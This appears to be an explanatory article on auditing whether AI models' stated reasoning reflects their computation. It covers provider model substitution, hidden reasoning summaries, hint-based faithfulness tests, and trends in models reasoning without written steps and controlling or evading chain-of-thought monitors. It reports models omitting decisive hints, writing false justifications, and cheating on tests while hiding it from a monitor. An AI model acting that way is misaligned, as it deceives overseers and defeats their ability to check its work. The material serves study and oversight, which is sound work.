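# Verifying an AI Model's Stated Reasoning Against Its Computation

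## The two questions a relying party has to settle

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and people who depend on the answer tend to read that reasoning as an explanation of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Whether the reasoning can explain the answer or help interpret the model depends on how the text relates to the arithmetic the model carried out.

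The relying party is the person or organization that acts on a model's output and wants grounds to trust it, such as a user, customer, auditor or regulator. The provider is whoever runs the model and returns its output. Usually the relying party sees only the returned text and has no access to the model or its computation, which the provider can inspect.

### How a language model writes text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same while the model is in use. To find the next token, a computer runs the tokens so far through the network once, which is called a forward pass. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms one after another. Each layer applies its own weights and mixes in information from earlier positions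 in the text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The probabilities do not yet settle the text. The software around the network draws one token, usually at random with the more probable tokens favoured, and this step is called sampling. The software then adds the token to the passage and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

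S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

where S<sub>0</sub> is the user's input, S<sub>k</sub> is the sequence after k steps, M is the model together with the random draw, and ⊕ means "append". If one counts the random seed (the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers) as part of the input, the next token follows from the sequence, rounding differences between machines aside. Nothing but the sequence passes from one step to the next. Servers do store earlier intermediate results in a key-value cache to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could compute afresh from the tokens.

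An execution trace is a record of the intermediate values a model computes during a run. It is provable if a second party can check that it is correct. A full trace for a reply of a few hundred words would hold the activations for every layer at every token, in a very large table of numbers with no labels that a person could read.

### The chain of thought as output and as memory

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. It consists of ordinary tokens, generated in the same loop as the answer. It is both output that people can read and working memory for the model, because every later forward pass takes it as input.

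The network needs such a memory because a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that the number of sequential steps grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied what these extra steps add in theory in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, provably cannot solve some simple problems, such as whether two points in a graph are connected, if they must answer at once. They can compute more if they first write enough intermediate tokens.

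In a task designed to show this effect, researchers trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of elements of a mathematical group, where each partial product depends on the one before. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, up to 128 elements. When the researchers erased these written steps before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance.

*Galactica* (2022), a paper on a language model for science that predates today's reasoning models, described the text written in chain-of-thought prompting as an external memory. Levy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board before each reset. This person would write what the next round needs, which might leave out sums done in the head and might include private abbreviations. The board therefore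 affects the result, but an onlooker can still misread it. Similarly, He and colleagues note that their theorems do not require the chain to be faithful or readable.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) read the same facts more hopefully in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into the text, and that by default people can understand the reasoning it writes there. They limit the claim to hard tasks and present architectures, since experimental designs that reason for longer inside the activations might not need to write anything down. Many decisions that matter to a business are not hard in this sense; a model may be able to compare two quotes, for example, without writing out any steps.

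### The supplier example

Suppose a company uses a language model as a purchasing agent. The prompt contains quotes from suppliers A and B for the same part. B's price is slightly lower, but A delivers a week sooner. A pasted email further down mentions that the purchasing manager favours B. The model writes that it is choosing B because B has the lower price, and it places the order.

Readers will find no mistake in this text, since B is cheaper and price is a legitimate reason to choose it. But the manager's line may have decided the model's choice, in which case the model would have picked A without the email. The company's auditor, the relying party here, has two things to find out.

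- **The execution question:** did this model, with these weights and this input, produce this text?
- **The faithfulness question:** does the text describe what determined the answer?

The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Suppose the provider ran the contracted model on exactly the prompt the company sent and returned the text unchanged, but the manager's line tipped the choice. The execution was correct, but the stated reason is still wrong. Suppose instead that the provider secretly sent the request to a smaller, cheaper model, and the price difference it cited did determine its choice. The stated reason is then correct, but the company can't use its own trials of the contracted model to judge the one that placed the order.

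A provable execution trace would settle the execution question for this order. It would not by itself settle the faithfulness question, because its entries are numbers with no labels such as "price" or "manager". Someone would still have to work out which numbers represent the price, which represent the email, and which affected the choice. The chain of thought is readable, but it is not a record of the run.

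Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. If price and the manager's preference both pushed the model towards B, for example, a text that mentions only price is incomplete rather than simply false. Barez and colleagues require a stated reason to be causally relevant, which it is not if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. They also require the account to be complete, meaning that it discloses the relevant causes, though not every internal calculation. Their third requirement is that the reasoning be sound. Soundness is better treated separately here, because a model that wrote "the manager likes B, so B" might be accurately reporting a poor reason.

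The paper's example is similar to the supplier case. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model works out the third side as 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, the model may write 32 in its last step as though it had done the addition, and never mention the hint. A reader can catch this error by checking the addition. The purchasing agent's case is harder because its text contains no such error.

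The execution question has a statistical cousin with which it is easily confused. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ask whether the distribution of a provider's outputs, P<sub>actual</sub>(y|x), equals the distribution of the advertised model, P<sub>spec</sub>(y|x), over the prompts x that a user is likely to send. If the provider sends only a share p of requests to the right model, the user sees the mixture

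P<sub>mixed</sub>(y|x) = p · P<sub>spec</sub>(y|x) + (1 − p) · P<sub>alt</sub>(y|x)

and the closer p is to one, the harder the mixture is to tell from honest service. Honest service is itself not a single distribution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, point out that providers can serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so an audit has to tolerate a whole family of distributions. They report that theirs can detect substitution in 10% of requests from a few hundred queries. That is useful to someone choosing a provider. It leaves open which model handled the order to supplier B.

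### How the relying party can be misled

Most simply, a provider can swap in a different model from the one it advertises. According to Cai and colleagues, it might do this because a smaller model or a quantised copy (one with weights rounded to fewer digits) costs less to run, or because it is busy and needs to reroute requests to whatever has spare capacity. Asking the model for its name is little help, because Cai and colleagues could usually get Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to identify themselves as Meta's Llama by adding one sentence to the prompt.

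The practice seems common, at least among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. It found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each claim to serve one named model) at three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen queries with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, what the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, against 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but does not prove it, and that poor performance alone does not identify the cause.

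A provider can also keep the named model but change how it handles some requests. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the documentation of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to the passage, safeguards invisible to the user would make the model less effective for some requests about developing frontier language models. They would do this by modifying the prompt, adding numbers called steering vectors to the activations, or lightly retraining the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff and would make the safeguards visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it promised that flagged requests would openly fall back to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an arrangement in which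 the response names the model that answered. Declaring the switch is a clear improvement, but the relying party still has to trust the provider to name the right model.

A relying party also has to settle whether the reasoning it receives is the text the model produced. A provider could edit the reasoning before returning it, and several openly return something other than the original. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, though many models omit it unless the customer asks for it. The response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer passes back in later turns but cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that reasoning tokens are not visible through its API, although they take up space in the context and customers pay for them.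 Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models after it returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

A summary adds a step between the auditor and the computation. Suppose the purchasing agent did write in its raw chain of thought that the manager would be pleased with B. The summarising model might omit the remark as a minor detail. The auditor would then see an unfaithful account even though the original was faithful, and could not tell which model had left the remark out.

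An honest provider may still be wrong about what ran on its machines. An intruder, a dishonest employee or the operator of a rented data centre could replace the weights, alter the prompt in memory or change the sampling software. The provider would then give a false account of the run in good faith.

Even with all of that excluded, the model's own account may be wrong or misleading. Without any intention to deceive, a model can give a plausible reason that its computation did not depend on, and researchers have found many cases of this. A model can also conceal its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, the text can look harmless while the harmful part of the reasoning happens in the activations.

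### What the relying party can see

Most customers can only send prompts and read answers, with the chain of thought shown in full, in summary or not at all. Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote and to likely alternatives. In a March 2025 survey of providers, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI returned these for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step and Anthropic returned none. An auditor with only text can still rerun the purchase without the manager's line and see whether the order changes, provided the same model runs both times.

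An auditor can check far more with access to the model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on the same prompt, read the full chain of thought and record every activation. For a closed model, an auditor or regulator would need the provider's cooperation. A provider could also show activations while withholding the weights, but the auditor would then have to trust that they came from the run in question. A company that rents an open-weight model from a host has an exact reference copy but still cannot see what ran on the host's servers.

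Hardware evidence is meant to fill that gap. Some processors can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the device and the software running on it. A customer who can't see the model's weights or activations can still receive an attestation if the provider uses such hardware and passes it on.

The provider's staff have all of these kinds of access. For them, the execution question is mostly about securing their systems, but the faithfulness question is as unresolved as it is for anyone else. The table lists the access each kind of check needs and the question it addresses.

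| Kind of check | What the relying party needs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes | Repeated use of the model; for edits to the reasoning, control over the chain of thought | Faithfulness |
| Compare the text with the model's internal activity | Activations, and usually the weights | Faithfulness |
| Compare many outputs with those of a reference model | Text, sometimes log probabilities, and a trusted source of reference outputs | Execution, for a provider's traffic as a whole |
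| Compute the run again | Weights, input and sampling settings | Execution |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof, and a commitment (a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them) | Execution |
| Hardware attestation | A signed statement from the processor, and known values to compare it with | Execution, as far as device and software |

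## Why written reasoning can differ from the computation behind it

A model's written reasoning can differ from its computation without any software fault or intent to mislead. The purchasing agent could write that B has the lower price when the manager's line determined what it ordered. Neither the network's design nor the usual training method prevents this.

### How little of a forward pass reaches the text

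Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 numbers per token. That is 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token, not counting values computed inside the layers. Each output token is one of 128,256 vocabulary entries, so it conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(128,256) ≈ 17 bits of information. Many of the activations are probably redundant, but a token can still convey only a tiny part of the computation that produced it.

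The network can also process the price, the delivery date and the email in parallel within one pass, but the text must describe them one at a time. A sentence about the price doesn't show how much the email affected the result.

Later tokens can depend on a fact that the reasoning never mentions. Each layer uses an operation called attention to draw on the activations at earlier positions, so the manager's line in the prompt can influence every new token directly, without being copied into the reasoning. A chain of thought is useful as memory for intermediate results, such as a running total, but it is an unreliable guide to influences that were available from the start.

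### Answers settled before the reasoning

If a question is easy enough, the model may be able to compute the answer before it writes any reasoning. Let x be the prompt, c a chain of thought and a an answer. The probability that the model gives answer a is

P(a|x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c|x) · P(a|x, c)

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. If P(a|x, c) is almost the same for every likely c, the reasoning has no effect on the answer. The model would order from B after a paragraph on price, a paragraph on delivery or no paragraph at all. It will usually write a sensible justification anyway, since it learned from human text, in which people who announce a decision tend to give respectable reasons for it. Researchers who read activations have found answers settled early in this way, and experiments with planted hints have shown models leaving the decisive hint out of their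 reasoning.

The equation also allows the reasoning to affect the answer and still mislead. The prompt influences which chain the model writes, through P(c|x). The manager's line might make the model more likely to write about price than about delivery, and the paragraph about price might then lead it to B. An auditor who replaced that paragraph with one about delivery would see the order change and could conclude that price was the reason, even though the model wrote about price because of the email.

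### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score R depends only on the answer, training raises the expected score by following its gradient:

∇E[R(a)] = E[R(a) · ∇ log P(c, a|x)]

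The reasoning c appears in the probability but not in the score. Each update therefore makes all the tokens of a successful attempt more likely, including its reasoning. Two chains of reasoning that end in the same answer get the same score, even if one accurately describes the model's computation and the other is invented.

Training does favour accuracy where a mistake in the text would spoil the result. If a model writes down a wrong subtotal and then reads it back, the total will probably be wrong too. Training doesn't favour accurate statements of motive in this way. It doesn't penalise the purchasing agent for leaving out the email, as long as the order is good.

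Rewarding a model for correct answers does not require it to reason in ordinary language. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed drift away from legible English as one of four threats to the readability of reasoning.

Developers could instead reward the reasoning for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that does this with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

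I(C; A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X, C)

Here H is the uncertainty about the output A, first for a reader who has only the prompt X and then for one who has also read the reasoning C. The reward is high when the reasoning removes much of that uncertainty. The researchers tried the reward on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had been trained to compress it. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the reward also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

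This would help someone who wants to predict what a model is about to do. It would help the company's auditor less, because a reader can predict an order to B from a paragraph that gives price as the only reason, so that paragraph could receive a high reward without mentioning the email.

### Training against what the text says

Developers can also penalise reasoning that shows signs of misconduct. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by exploiting flaws in the tests, while a second model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they strongly penalised reasoning that the second model flagged, the trained model kept cheating but largely stopped mentioning it.

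The incentives explain this result. With a penalty, the score becomes R(a) − λD(c), where D(c) is the second model's suspicion score for the text and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, but it may then fail the task. If it cheats without writing about it, it avoids the penalty and keeps the reward, so training reinforces this behaviour whenever the model produces it.

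OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought during RL, but it later found that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It reported no clear loss of monitorability in them, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The incident still shows that a relying party can't use a stated policy alone to infer how a developer trained a model.

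A provider that shows customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning has less reason to train the raw reasoning to look presentable. OpenAI gave a version of this argument when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. But a second model writes the summary, and its developer may well have trained it to write what customers like to read.

### Solving problems without written steps

In his talk, Korbak gave two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can work. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of it even when told to. Researchers can measure how far each reason holds for a particular model, and both have weakened in recent models.

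To measure what a model can do without written steps, researchers ask for the answer straight away and see how hard the problems can get. They usually express difficulty as the time t that a skilled person would need, and fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, and h is called its 50% time horizon.

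The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how well models can solve problems without written working before their release. In its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives the report's figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

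Both numbers are estimates of difficulty, and other measurements suggest they are imprecise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a broader set of tasks, puts Astra's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes. Astra solved so many of the tasks that its limit was hard to determine. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes only by 2028, so even the low end of their range is ahead of that forecast.

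Astra also did much better than earlier models on sequential tasks, such as following a chain of references through a table, where a network of fixed depth should most need to write down its steps. The theorems about transformers still hold, but they concern problems that grow without limit and don't determine the length at which a particular network will fail. For Astra, that length is well beyond what many everyday decisions require.

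OpenAI has studied where the capacity comes from. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, traces the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and training data written by other models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and perplexity measures how well it has learned to do so:

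perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(t<sub>i</sub>|t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>i−1</sub>))

for a text of N tokens t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>N</sub>. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more without written reasoning. Developers lower perplexity whenever they make a better base model, so this part of the problem comes with ordinary progress. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up.

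Some changes in architecture also allowed more computation between one written token and the next. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. If a network has L layers and runs a block of k of them r times, the number of sequential steps per token rises from L to L + (r − 1)k. For example, a network with 80 layers that runs a block of 40 four times takes 200 steps per token.

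How much this matters in Astra is disputed. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, OpenAI attributed the decline in monitorability to greater capability, not to recurrent depth or direct pressure on the reasoning. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider whether newer pretraining data contains many descriptions of laboratories monitoring chains of thought. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that some of OpenAI's safety researchers were worried about the architecture. The November study does not settle the dispute, because a change can improve unwritten reasoning in general and still account for little of the difference between Astra and its predecessor.

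Cost also pushes developers to have models write out less of their reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк, in its article on the November study, cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to reach the same answer, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

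### Control over the written reasoning

Controllability is how often a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought while still doing the task. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control, a test of controllability described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. They created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from established benchmarks in science, general knowledge, tool use and programming, and pairing each with one instruction about the reasoning text. An instruction might be to write only in lower case, add a given word to every sentence, or avoid certain words that the problem naturally calls for. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow their instruction.

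The 13 models tested did badly at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", a logical operation. The model used the word, noted in its reasoning that it had done so, and then used it four more times. The same models followed comparable instructions in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their poor results.

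Accounts differ on the highest score. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models it tested, while The Decoder reports 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and says that most models stayed below 10%. OpenAI may have left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of its range because the model was about a year old by then, although it is among the 13 models that Shivam lists in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. By either account, models followed such instructions far less often in their reasoning than in their answers.

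Larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher on controllability than smaller ones, and all of them scored lower when they reasoned for longer. In a small open-weight model called OLMo, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores slightly, by up to four percentage points according to The Decoder. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

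They did not stay low for long. OpenAI began reporting the measure in its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that it publishes with new models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the figures from the card for GPT-6 Astra, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Reasoning texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
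| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures can be compared with one another but not directly with the March range, because control depends on the length of the reasoning and the card uses a fixed, fairly short length. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, scored 0.3% on chains of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. AISI's tests show the same dependence. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words.

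The November study attributes part of the rise to training, and found that RL and model-generated data can both increase controllability. This appears to contradict the March result for OLMo, but that experiment trained one small model on mathematics alone, while a commercial model goes through RL on many kinds of task, including some that reward following instructions closely. The effect of RL may therefore depend on what it rewards, so a relying party can't assume that more RL makes reasoning either more or less controllable.

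OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the text

The best reason to keep reading chains of thought is that the network has a fixed depth, so a long enough calculation has to pass through written tokens. Korbak and colleagues add that the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably take elaborate planning, some of which would probably appear in the text.

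*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer the model could have reached anyway from reasoning that carries out part of the computation. When the researchers made tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, the models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor unless they had substantial help. Much of the evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from easy questions, where the written reasoning can be a rationalisation, so it may be a poor guide to tasks that take hours.

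This argument has held up better for long tasks than for short ones. Recurrent depth weakens it only partly, because it lets a model take more steps between tokens, but still a finite number. Planning a project of several weeks would still exceed what anyone has measured in a model that writes nothing down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking could be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also still considers monitoring useful, although it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

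Even on a hard task, the argument applies only to what the model needs to write down. If the purchasing agent had to plan deliveries from forty suppliers, it would probably have to write out intermediate schedules, which an auditor could check. It would still not need to write that the manager likes B.

### What the two measures imply for ordinary use

A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still use them when it has room to write. Astra's 40-minute figure indicates how much reasoning could be missing from the text, but not how much usually is. Comparing two quotes takes a person a few minutes at most, so the purchasing agent could have reached its decision without writing the paragraph about price. Determining whether it did would require evidence from that particular order.

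Controllability scores come from tests in which someone explicitly tells the model what to do with its reasoning. AISI limits its finding to such tests and gives no figures on how often models shape their reasoning unprompted. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Инк reports that in some of its trials the models with more control were no better at evading monitoring, and that the researchers do not treat control as proof of deliberate deception. A model can also behave better than its predecessor while offering weaker grounds for trusting its reasoning. According to Financial Express, Astra raised about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

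A low controllability score also provides only limited reassurance. It suggests that a model would struggle to keep a topic out of its reasoning on purpose, but a model could also omit something without trying to. Even with a controllability of 0.1%, the purchasing agent could leave out the email because it may simply write the most natural justification for an order, which is price.

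## Testing faithfulness by changing the input or the reasoning text

An auditor can check for this kind of omission by repeating the purchase without the manager's line. If the agent then tends to choose A, the line affected the order, and reasoning that mentions only price left it out. Researchers usually measure faithfulness this way, by changing the prompt or the reasoning text and checking how the answer changes.

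### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a bias planted in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples where the right answer's position followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

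In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each with and without a hint pointing to one option. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a claim that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

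In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the models often wrote false justifications for these answers.

### Scoring the supplier example

Suppose the auditor collects the prompts from 400 past purchases, removes any sign of the manager's preference and runs each prompt once. The agent chooses A in 250 of them. The auditor adds the manager's line to those 250 prompts and runs them again. The counts below are invented.

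| Result | Orders |
|---|---|
| Agent chose A without the line | 250 |
| Switched to B when the auditor added the line | 80 |
| Switched to B and mentioned the line in the reasoning | 24 |
| Switched to B when the auditor repeated the prompt without the line | 20 |

The uncorrected score is the share of switches in which the reasoning mentions the line, or 24/80 = 30%. But a model that samples its tokens at random will sometimes change its answer anyway. The last row suggests that about 20 of the 80 switches would have happened without the line, so the line caused about 60. If the reasoning never mentions the line in the 20 chance switches, the corrected score is 24/60 = 40%.

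Chen and colleagues also had to correct for answers that change by chance. With more than two options, one can estimate the number of chance switches without an extra run. Let p be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and q the share that switch to some other new option. With n options, there are n − 2 such others. If chance switches spread evenly, about q/(n − 2) of the answers would have reached the hinted option by chance, so the hint caused a fraction

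α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

of the switches to it. Dividing the uncorrected score by α gives the corrected one. In the supplier example α is 60/80 = 0.75, and 30% divided by 0.75 is again 40%.

The score does not cover the 150 purchases in which the agent chose B from the start, although the line might have influenced some of those too. The auditor also cannot tell which 60 of the 80 switches the line caused.

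### Results for open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained very little of the difference.

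DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Young also ran the models at temperature 0, so they always picked the most probable token, and counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint.

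The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to the scores. Young rescored the same cases with a program that searched for telltale phrases and sent only the texts without a match to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
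| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint is closest to the manager's line, and it has the widest gap between the phrase search and the Claude judge. The phrase search counted any text that mentioned the professor's opinion, while the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on it. The results can differ because a model can mention someone's opinion, claim to set it aside and then follow it. An auditor who reads that "97% of texts acknowledged the hint" needs to know which method produced the figure.

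Omissions are more frequent in the final answer, which is all that many customers see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and the answer. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. These figures are rough because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which may appear in a long chain of thought for other reasons. The gap is still too large for an auditor to treat an answer's short explanation as a substitute for the full reasoning.

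### Editing the reasoning

A hint test checks whether the text mentions one particular influence. It doesn't show whether the model used the rest of its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning of Claude models and letting the model answer from the edited version. They used four kinds of edit:

- **Truncation:** cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same, the model did not need the missing part.
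- **Inserted mistakes:** change a step so that it is wrong. If the model relies on that step, the error should carry through to the answer.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. Here the answer should stay the same. If it changes, the model may have been using something in the wording that a reader would not notice.
- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens such as dots. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was unnecessary, though the extra tokens may have given the network more time to compute.

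The effect of such edits varied greatly between tasks. A model can depend on its written steps in arithmetic but barely use them on a general knowledge question.

In the supplier example, the auditor could change "B has the lower price" to "A has the lower price" and let the agent continue. If the agent then ordered from A, that would show that the sentence influenced its choice. If it still ordered from B, it might have ignored the sentence, or it might have reread the quotes and corrected the mistake. An unchanged choice is therefore ambiguous when the prompt contains the same facts as the reasoning.

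Many providers hide their models' reasoning, so customers can't edit it. Usually the closest they can get is to ask for the answer alone. Mehta (2026) did this with 100 school mathematics problems in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* Leaving out the reasoning changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini-3-flash-preview. Mehta counts reasoning as faithful when leaving it out changes the answer, since the reasoning then made a difference.

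This measure partly reflects how good a model is at mental arithmetic. A stronger model gets more answers right without writing anything and so looks less faithful, even if its written steps describe the calculation correctly. The measurements also look unstable, since Claude's score rose from 27% to 89.1% when Mehta drew five chains of thought per problem instead of one. Five chains from the same model at the same settings should be as faithful on average as one, so the measurement probably caused the jump.

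### Which steps mattered

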